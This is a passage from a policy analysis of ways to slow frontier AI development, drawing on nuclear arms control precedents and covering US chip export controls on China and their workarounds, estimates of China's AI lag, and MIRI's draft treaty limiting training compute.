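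President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, began to exceed them in July 2019, and ended the deal's extra inspections in February 2021. By late 2024 it could have made enough weapons-grade uranium for five or six bombs in less than two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Status of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2025). Restoring the deal would not have fully reversed this progress. State Department officials said that even if Iran had returned to full compliance, its breakout time would have been less than a year, because its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges. Similarly, researchers who improved their algorithms after an AI agreement collapsed would keep that knowledge if the agreement were restored.

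The deal's penalties were one-sided. If Iran broke its promises, another party could restore United Nations sanctions without risking a veto, whereas Iran's main response to an American exit was to start enriching uranium again. The Europeans used this power in August 2025, two months after the bombing, and the sanctions took effect in September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Report to Congress on Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026).

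The agreement kept Iran at a 12-month breakout time for about three and a half years, with inspectors in the country throughout. The bombing added less than a year to American estimates of the time Iran would need to finish a bomb, and it ended nearly all inspection. In the strikes' favor, American and Iranian officials both say Iran is no longer enriching uranium at all. The agreement never achieved that, and some of its limits would have begun to expire in January 2026.

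### North Korea

In 1994 American officials considered bombing North Korea's reactor complex, but negotiated instead. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze its plutonium program under IAEA monitoring. In return the United States promised fuel oil and help building two power reactors less suited to making bomb material.

The freeze lasted eight years, according to a CNAS commentary (2019). Both sides fell short of their promises. Washington repeatedly failed to deliver on time, and Pyongyang later began to enrich uranium in secret. The framework collapsed when American officials confronted Pyongyang about the enrichment in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

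North Korea cheated by a method the inspectors were not monitoring. A limit on training compute would invite similar cheating, since a state could keep its big data centers under the threshold while it looked for better algorithms or spread the work among smaller sites.

North Korea's cheating does not show that the United States was right to abandon the Agreed Framework. The United States responded to cheating on uranium enrichment, the slower route to a bomb, by giving up the freeze on plutonium production, the faster route. The bomb that North Korea tested in 2006 used plutonium. North Korea might eventually have built a bomb through enrichment, but probably not by 2006.

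### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons. It has no formal verification system, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes it as notoriously violated.

The Soviet Union was the worst violator of the Biological Weapons Convention, even though it was one of the three governments formally in charge of the treaty. After signing, it expanded its program, hid much of it inside a civilian drug-making organization, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. The United States suspected a breach early on, but the convention gave it no right to send inspectors.

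Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because a small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock in days and a vaccine factory uses much of the same equipment as a weapons plant. When governments negotiated a verification protocol in the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against it because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Companies that build frontier AI models have at least as much to protect.

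Treaty members may also leave their inspection rights unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites, but no member has ever done so.

An AI program is partly like each of these cases, since its chips resemble centrifuges and its model weights resemble a bacterial culture.

### Inspectors, rivals and rewards

Nuclear inspection works because experts from hostile countries can check the same physical measurement and agree on it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test that would reveal a harmful system before it did harm. This is most serious for a treaty that limits what models can do, since inspectors could still count chips under a treaty that limited their number. Even the nuclear system took time to build. The IAEA was 13 years old before its members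 agreed on a standard model for full inspections.

The superpowers also shared an interest in keeping other countries from getting the bomb. Coe and Vaynman argue that if Washington had let its allies build bombs, Moscow would have let its own allies do the same, and both would have lost influence over them. So the two governments worked together to deny the bomb to allies and enemies, as Coe explains in Saunders and colleagues' roundtable. They did this in the 1960s, while each was still rapidly enlarging its own arsenal.

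Washington and Beijing could make a similar bargain to keep the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and small states while still competing with each other. This has a stronger precedent than a mutual halt. It would probably require Chinese companies to stop publishing the weights of their best models.

Rewards helped as well, partly because they brought inspectors. A Belfer Center brief uses declassified American intelligence to show that the United States noticed weapons programs sooner in countries with nuclear energy programs and was more likely to punish them. The AI equivalent of reactor technology would be access to advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes an AI inspection agency whose members could get such access, but predicts that the members would be American allies. China objects to the chip controls, and the allies fear Chinese spying. Such a body would have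 unequal membership, like the NPT, but would leave out China, the rival whose program Washington worries about most.

Penalties are the hardest part to apply to AI. South Korea and Taiwan gave in because they relied on the United States for protection as well as trade, and China does not rely on it for protection. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September 2026 (Weiss 2026, *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile*), but a referral of China or the United States would end in a veto. Miller warned in 2024 that American penalties were losing force everywhere, as governments insulated their economies and stopped trusting Washington to lift sanctions after a deal.

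### Whether the threat of force helped

North Korea signed the Agreed Framework within months of a crisis in which it had reason to fear an attack, so the threat may have helped produce the deal. CSIS also counts the threat of force among the pressures that keep NPT members from building a bomb. Both points fit Bas and Coe's theory, in which an attack is the alternative to a deal.

But a threat helps bargaining only if giving in ends the danger, and governments have learned from recent history to doubt that it will. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War, yet the sanctions stayed in place and the United States invaded in 2003. Libya gave up its nuclear program later that year, and NATO intervened against its government in 2011. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s, and Russia invaded in 2022. Nuclear restraint did not cause these attacks,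 but a government deciding whether to disarm will still notice them.

In a June 2026 memorandum of understanding with the United States, Iran reaffirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. In November it told the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening more attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Fear of bombing may be keeping Iran from enriching uranium, but it has not persuaded the government to let inspectors back in.

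Hendrycks and Khoja expect fear of sabotage to make states open their data centers. North Korea's behavior in 1994 supports this, because it accepted monitoring under a threat that Washington had not carried out. Iran's behavior after 2025 is evidence against it, because Iran had already been attacked and more attacks seemed likely. Two cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest a threat may lose much of its bargaining value once a government carries it out.

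### Limits between the superpowers

An agreement to slow frontier AI would have to bind the two leading countries, so American and Soviet arms limits are a closer precedent than the NPT, which mostly bound countries that had no bomb.

For years, Soviet objections to inspectors on Soviet soil blocked agreement on limiting nuclear arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the first limits in 1972, when they settled for checking compliance without inspectors, using satellites, seismographs and intelligence. They also promised not to interfere with each other's monitoring, a rule that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) traces through four treaties. The 1972 agreement capped launchers because satellites can count missile silos but cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile.

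| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Number of long-range missile launchers | Satellites and other outside monitoring | Expired in 1977 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Missile defenses | Satellites and other outside monitoring | United States left in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites and on-site inspections | United States left in 2019 |
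| START I, 1991 | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | Satellites, data exchanges and hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each | Satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspections | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |

Fifteen years passed between the first limits and the first treaty with on-site inspections. Each side also had so many warheads that a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance. Cheating could matter far more in AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. A secret program that gained a year could change which country was ahead, so an AI agreement would need good inspections from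 the start.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives a more hopeful comparison of nuclear and AI verification. It argues that inspectors in both fields must track dual-use items across a whole country, protect secrets, and check companies as well as governments. It judged that states would accept less intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons because they ranked AI lower as a security threat, but expected that to change if the dangers became more pressing.

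China was not a party to any of the agreements in the table. President Trump declined a Russian offer to observe New START's main limits for another year and said he wanted a wider agreement that included China, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*. China is rapidly enlarging its nuclear arsenal, and American officials have accused it of secretly testing a nuclear device in 2020. It has joined multilateral treaties, including the NPT, but has never agreed with the United States on numerical limits on its nuclear forces.

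## What chip export controls have done to Chinese AI

Unlike a treaty, export controls do not require China's agreement. Since October 2022 the United States has limited the computing power that Chinese AI developers can buy. Officials have changed the limits so often that there is no single steady policy whose effect can be measured.

| Date | What Washington did | Chinese access |
|---|---|---|
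| October 2022 | Restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Set stricter performance limits and covered Chinese-owned companies abroad | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Restricted high-bandwidth memory and more foreign-made equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide license requirement | Unchanged, since nobody enforced it |
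| April 2025 | Required licenses for Nvidia's H20 chip | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Let H20 sales resume | Looser |
| January 2026 | Began to consider licenses for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted rented computing and sales to five more countries | Tighter |

### From the first rule to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that writes the controls, aims to keep China from buying or making advanced chips.

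Nvidia designed chips for China to fit just under each export limit. The 2022 rule capped a chip's speed and the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly. The 2023 rule blocked those chips by limiting total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has about 15 percent of the TPP of the H100, its leading chip in 2023.

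The United States widened its limits on Chinese chipmaking in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended American authority over equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The bureau also added 140 organizations to the Entity List, its trade blacklist, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024).

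A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required companies that make or package advanced logic chips to presume that the chips fall under the controls unless the companies can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order chips from Taiwan through a front company.

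President Trump then loosened several of the limits. In May 2025 his administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers for chip purchases and had been published in President Biden's last week in office. The administration had stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April by requiring licenses for it, but in July it said it would grant them. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

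The H200 is much more powerful than the H20, though it is two generations behind Nvidia's newest family, Rubin, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Trump said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could have it, and a rule published in January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out the terms:

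- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States, and could not cut into American supply.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including customer screening.
- Chips entering the United States on their way to China faced a 25 percent tariff.

Washington approved ten buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries Reuters' reporting, says about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong to enter mainland China in November 2026, and several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended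 on October 25. On November 17 it said it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) quotes Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying China had largely refused deliveries before then.

For much of 2026, the Chinese government contributed to China's chip shortage by turning chips away, so the American controls were responsible for only part of the shortage.

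### Rented computing and the bills in Congress

Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could still rent time on them. Data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought Nvidia chips and served Chinese customers. The October 2023 rule covered exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly mention computing sold as a service. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security now says such rentals have been illegal since 2023.

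The bureau released a rule aimed at this trade on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. Treasury officials and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (Officials now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence," because an executive order tells them to. The rule covers ordinary AI chips.)

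The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows that the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million TPP (total processing performance), counted across linked data centers, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). If a data center will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers to verify compliance, the rule presumes that the supplier knew. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the seller reports the shipment.

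The rule has two obvious weaknesses. The bureau will review applications case by case, so a more lenient official could approve many of them. The rule also exempts computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that pick videos or products for users, so someone would have to verify that the rented chips were used only for that purpose.

Congress may soon make some of this harder to reverse. By early December, leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defense bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland describes them in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would further restrict the chipmaking machines that ASML of the Netherlands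 and Tokyo Electron of Japan can sell to Chinese factories. American officials would first negotiate with the Dutch and Japanese governments, then impose the limits whether or not they agreed. Lawmakers softened the bill so that foreign engineers could still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or inventory. Such tracking could also be used in a treaty. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on November 30 Nvidia said it would require computing providers outside the United States to install software that can locate its processors. None of the three bills had become law by December 5. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) also describes the Remote Access Security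 Act, which the House has passed and which would let the Commerce Department directly license remote access to controlled chips.

### Why fewer chips mean slower progress

An AI developer needs chips to try out ideas, to train its main models and to run the finished models for customers, and a chip doing one of these jobs can't do another at the same time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American company has 60,000 chips, a Chinese one has 20,000, and each needs 15,000 to serve its users. The American company then has 45,000 left for research and training and the Chinese company has 5,000, which is nine times fewer, although it has only three times fewer chips in total.

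A Chinese company short of chips could shift some from serving customers to research, but it would lose revenue and usage data. Or it could publish its model weights so that users run the model on their own hardware. A shortage of chips for serving customers may be one of many reasons Chinese companies release weights.

Worse chips have a similar effect. A developer with only H20s needs almost seven of them to match the processing performance of one H100, and has to connect, power and cool them all. The penalty is smaller for some work, such as answering users' questions, because the chip often spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and the H20 has plenty of memory.

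The threshold in the November rule equals the peak performance of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent of their peak speed, 750 such chips would need nearly 11 years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong could in principle do it in about five days. A lab that stays below the November threshold can still run useful small experiments, but it cannot train a frontier model.

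### Ways around the controls

Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that rented chips abroad could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027 (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*). The share at the leading labs may be higher. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which American officials have never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. But DePue published this conclusion in a social media post, and Singh does not establish how the labs got access to the chips, so the claim needs more support.

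Smuggling is harder to measure. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, used to deny that anyone was diverting chips to China. In closed testimony on December 1, 2026, he acknowledged that some American AI chips had ended up there, according to Representative Gregory Meeks, though he did not say that they were Nvidia's. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) bases this account on lawmakers who were in the room and plan to release the transcript.

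Huang was testifying because of his relationship with a Chinese executive who, American officials say, had contact with a Chinese spy agency. She had worked at Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that officials suspect of helping to divert Nvidia chips. Huang says he had no reason to think she was a spy, and Beijing denies trying to spy on him. He lost his job for 11 days over the scandal, which did more than any new smuggling estimate to bring the rental rule and the three bills forward.

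Sellers and host countries had already begun to check more closely. In July Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers and told data center operators that more than half their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to *China threatens 'countermeasures'* in Tom's Hardware. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and power use.

Chinese companies also trained on chips they had bought legally before the rules changed. DeepSeek said it used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model underlying R1. The first rule did not cover the H800, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, so R1, the model that startled Washington in January 2025, depended on that gap. Stockpiles of such chips delay the effect of a ban.

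China's own chips have not filled the gap. Head Topics' *Trump Orders Nvidia Board to Reinstate Jensen Huang as CEO* cites estimates by Epoch AI that Nvidia supplies nearly two-thirds of the world's AI chips, Google a quarter and Huawei 3 percent. Huawei's share understates Chinese production because China has other chipmakers. DeepSeek is nevertheless moving its work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. It has to rewrite software that it built for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. The rewriting is slow and expensive but only has to happen once.

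Developers can also make do with less computing power by using more efficient algorithms, which DeepSeek's engineers became famous for. But a lab with more chips can adopt these methods too once they are published, and it then has both more chips and better algorithms.

The last workaround is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one and so benefits indirectly from American computing power. Many American researchers think Chinese labs owe much of their progress to it, though several of those labs deny this. American companies have begun to hide their models' step-by-step reasoning, and Anthropic described stronger defenses against distillation in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Gan's finding about followers that absorb a leader's ideas is a reason to take these defenses seriously. Distillation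 helps a lab follow closely, but it works only when a stronger model already exists.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the lag in late 2026 range from about three months to ten, partly because researchers are comparing different things. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) took to match a closed American model's earlier score. Epoch AI uses its own capability index, which combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* pools about 110 results from 17 benchmarks and separates the eight with private questions from the nine with public ones. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI report that compared the cybersecurity capabilities of GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, with those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

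| Comparison with the best closed models | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open models on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
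| GLM 5.3 on cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware |

Public benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, because a developer can train on the questions, or on very similar ones, and score well without being equally good at anything else. The private tests and the cybersecurity comparison therefore deserve more weight in judging what a Chinese model could do in a war, and they show a gap of six to ten months.

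Comparing models over many years is also difficult because tests go out of date. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* treats 2022 to 2024 as a separate era, with four benchmarks that defined the state of the art then. Once both countries' models get nearly everything right on an old test, their scores converge even if one country's models are still more capable.

The United States leads China by more in computing power than in test scores. In Epoch AI's 2025 catalog of about 500 AI supercomputers, the United States had roughly 75 percent of the total computing power and China had 15 percent. The catalog misses clusters that their owners keep secret, and it counts chips by location, so a Malaysian data center full of Chinese customers adds nothing to China's share. Still, China was only months behind with perhaps a fifth of American capacity. Either computing power matters less than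 supporters of the controls assume, or Chinese developers were making up much of the difference with distillation and rented chips.

### Why the gap does not measure the controls

China's observed lag in AI is the lag it would have had without the controls plus the delay they caused, and nobody can observe either one separately. If China is now four months behind, the controls could have delayed it by one month, had it otherwise been three months behind, or by six months, had it otherwise been two months ahead.

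No export control applies to Amazon, yet its model Ergo is almost twice as far behind as Kimi. A company's lag reflects its talent, its data and its decisions about what to publish, as well as its hardware. Raschka and Epoch also compare open models with closed ones, so they measure both a difference in business strategy and a difference between countries.

The effect of the controls is also hard to judge because a model released in 2026 depends on chips that its developer bought or rented over several earlier years. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, more than two years after the controls began. DeepSeek was still using chips from before the 2023 rule, so this finding is weak evidence of what a ban that really cut off supply would do, though a critic could call it proof that the controls failed.

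The lag in months can also stay constant while the gap in capability grows. Epoch's average lag of four months corresponded to 8 points on its index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so the frontier was advancing by roughly 2 points a month. If American labs doubled that pace and Chinese labs stayed four months behind, the gap would grow to 16 points. By December the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

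Economists have no similar country without controls to compare China with. The closest thing to a calculation of how China would have done without them is Gan's model, in which his stand-in for chip restrictions delayed the follower only slightly. But Gan was modeling a state that cheats on a pause, not the history of chip controls.

Sudden changes in the rules offer better evidence, because researchers can compare Chinese labs before and after. The November rule is the biggest such change so far. If the Institute for Progress is right about rentals, full enforcement would cut China's AI computing by about a quarter. If Chinese capacity were doubling once a year, that loss would set the country back five months. The leading labs would lose a larger share if, as DePue believes, they rely on Blackwells.

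Some early signs point that way. Reuters reported that Zhipu had delayed its releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Bloomberg found unused computing capacity in Asian data centers after the rules tightened. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could grow to about nine months, from three to six. That estimate assumes that the defenses against distillation also work. Those defenses and the tighter rules arrived in the same autumn, so if Chinese models do fall behind in 2027, researchers will have trouble telling which one caused it. Zhipu's delays may also be due more to Nvidia's cutoff in July than to a rule that was only days old.

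The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI by some months, though a more exact figure is hard to justify. The controls leaked widely and Washington repeatedly reversed course, so the delay is weak evidence of what consistent controls could do. It is also weak evidence of whether Washington can keep controls consistent, which may be the more important question.

### Buying time

Supporters of the controls argue that gaining even a few months is worthwhile when no one dies for it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that China will build its own chip industry whatever Washington does, but that this will take many years and selling it chips in the meantime only gives it "a big boost." Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to an American lead that "is not irreversible." The Bureau of Industry and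 Security has a more specific concern, that China and other embargoed countries could use rented computing to train models that help design weapons of mass destruction, steal algorithms or run cyberattacks.

Huang takes the opposite view, and The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) describes the dispute. He says bans shield Chinese chipmakers from competition and push them to innovate, while sales keep China dependent on American technology. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared this strategy to a drug dealer's. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia wants a market that Huang has valued at $50 billion and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that the chips would supply.

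The H200 episode partly tested this argument. Washington offered the chips, and Beijing restricted them to reduce its reliance on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. That favors Amodei, since a government that turns away chips it needs will not become dependent on them. Huang could answer that four years of bans had convinced Beijing to reduce that reliance, and that it would not have restricted the chips in 2022. But China was investing heavily in semiconductors well before 2022, so the bans at most sped up an existing policy.

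The controls also cost American companies revenue, but the loss is smaller while other customers are short of chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could reduce Nvidia's 2027 data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief, said total revenue would not change because other customers were waiting for the same chips. The Dutch company ASML has more to lose, since it expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

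### Retaliation and the prospects for a deal

In December 2024, China retaliated against the Biden administration's wider chip curbs by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and military equipment. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. Its export controls on critical minerals helped push Washington into backing down during the 2025 trade war, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The truce that followed suspended the minerals ban and paused new Chinese controls on rare earths, the metals used in many magnets and weapons.

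Chinese officials describe the American rules as an abuse. In June 2026, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian responded to an American move to close chip loopholes by urging Washington to stop its "discriminatory measures against China," according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). The ministry went further after the November rule, accusing Washington of stretching the idea of national security and departing from what the two presidents had agreed. It also threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported.

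A week later China extended its pause on the minerals ban. Xi Jinping and Trump had met in Shenzhen during that week and, by the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that Beijing needs to stop the spiral of new controls and sees Trump as its best option for doing so. On this reading, the threat of tighter controls keeps China negotiating. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University thought the meeting was friendly but expected the US to keep competing with China, and warned that the aftermath of the Nvidia scandal could still set off a major escalation.

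The pause is short, however. The minerals ban could return after January 27, 2027, and the pause on rare earth controls ends on January 10. Beijing is holding back its strongest threat until it sees how Washington enforces the rental rule and whether Congress passes the three bills. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research said in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Trump has less room to deliver what he promised.

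The controls could help produce an agreement on AI, because access to chips is the most valuable thing Washington could offer in return for limits. But Trump suggested in November that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years anyway, once they were no longer the most advanced, which gives the offer the same weakness Coe found in rewards for nuclear restraint. A law banning sales for 18 months would make a refusal to sell more believable, but would also make it harder for a president to trade the chips for a treaty.

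The controls could also raise the risk of war, which the minerals dispute does not capture. A Chinese leader who believed that the controls would open a permanent gap in AI would be in the position of Fearon's declining state, which has reason to attack before it grows weaker. The danger is most immediate in Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips the controls cover. Beijing loses less from a war that stops the factories if Chinese companies can no longer order advanced chips there.

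Chinese self-sufficiency in chips, which Huang warns about, may reduce the danger that the controls provoke a war. A government that expects its own chips to catch up within a decade has a reason to wait. War is most likely if the controls work so well that Beijing gives up on catching up, and the leaks and reversals of the past four years have kept them far from that point.

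## Draft AI treaties and tests of how to verify them

A treaty would slow the United States and China together, so neither would have to fear that the other was gaining a permanent lead. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. They wrote the draft for a time when governments share that fear, and conceded that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign it.

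### What MIRI would ban

The draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Companies could keep using their existing models but could use no more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further. Outside declared and monitored sites, nobody could keep a cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

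These limits would have stopped frontier development in 2025. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train V3, and President Biden's order required developers only to report runs a hundred times larger than MIRI's ceiling. MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but it limits computing power because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

An executive council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would run the system, and each country could veto its decisions. Members would normally be able to sell AI chips to one another but not to non-members, so China would share control over chip exports. Both council members would have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment, even to another member, because MIRI worries that a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave.

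Article XII covers governments that defy the ban. If sanctions and other pressure had failed, or immediately in an emergency, a member could sabotage the offending project, seize its chips or bomb its data centers. The target could be a member, a former member or a country that never joined. The draft therefore combines all three ways of slowing a rival, with agreed limits for members, chip controls on outsiders, and force as a last resort.

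MIRI argues that the UN Charter permits early self-defense because the danger would develop so quickly. This is a much looser test than the one lawyers draw from the *Caroline* case. Treaty members would also promise in advance not to retaliate against a proportionate attack. That promise would be very hard to keep, because a Chinese government whose data centers American missiles had just destroyed would decide for itself whether the attack was proportionate. The council would review each attack, but it acts only by unanimous agreement, so it could condemn an American strike only with American consent.

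*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, an earlier MIRI report (Barnett and Scher 2025), rated the risk of war as low under an international halt and high in a world where states hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Both ratings are the authors' judgments, and the low one is hard to reconcile with Article XII, which keeps the threat of sabotage and adds air strikes. A halt would be safer than MAIM only if members seldom had a reason to use the article, which depends on whether inspectors could reassure them.

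### What 16 chips can do

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second in the low-precision format that MIRI assumes. Sixteen of them running at half their peak speed perform 1.6 × 10^16 a second. They would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level that requires approval, and two years to reach 10^24, the banned level. So a small group could reach the approval level without anyone noticing, but could not easily reach the banned one.

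At the same efficiency, a large data center with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and 10^26 in about 12 days. A government that expelled the inspectors could therefore finish a very large training run within two weeks, whereas the 2015 deal was meant to keep Iran a year away from having enough uranium for a bomb. MIRI considered having governments scrap their AI chips, after which a breakout might take a decade or more. It decided against this because existing models are useful and because it thinks good monitoring, backed by a willingness to enforce the rules, would be enough.

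The limits also weaken as algorithms improve. MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three every year. If that continued under the treaty, an unmonitored cluster would become steadily more useful.

| Years after signing | FLOP needed to match a 10^24 run at signing | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months |
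| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days |

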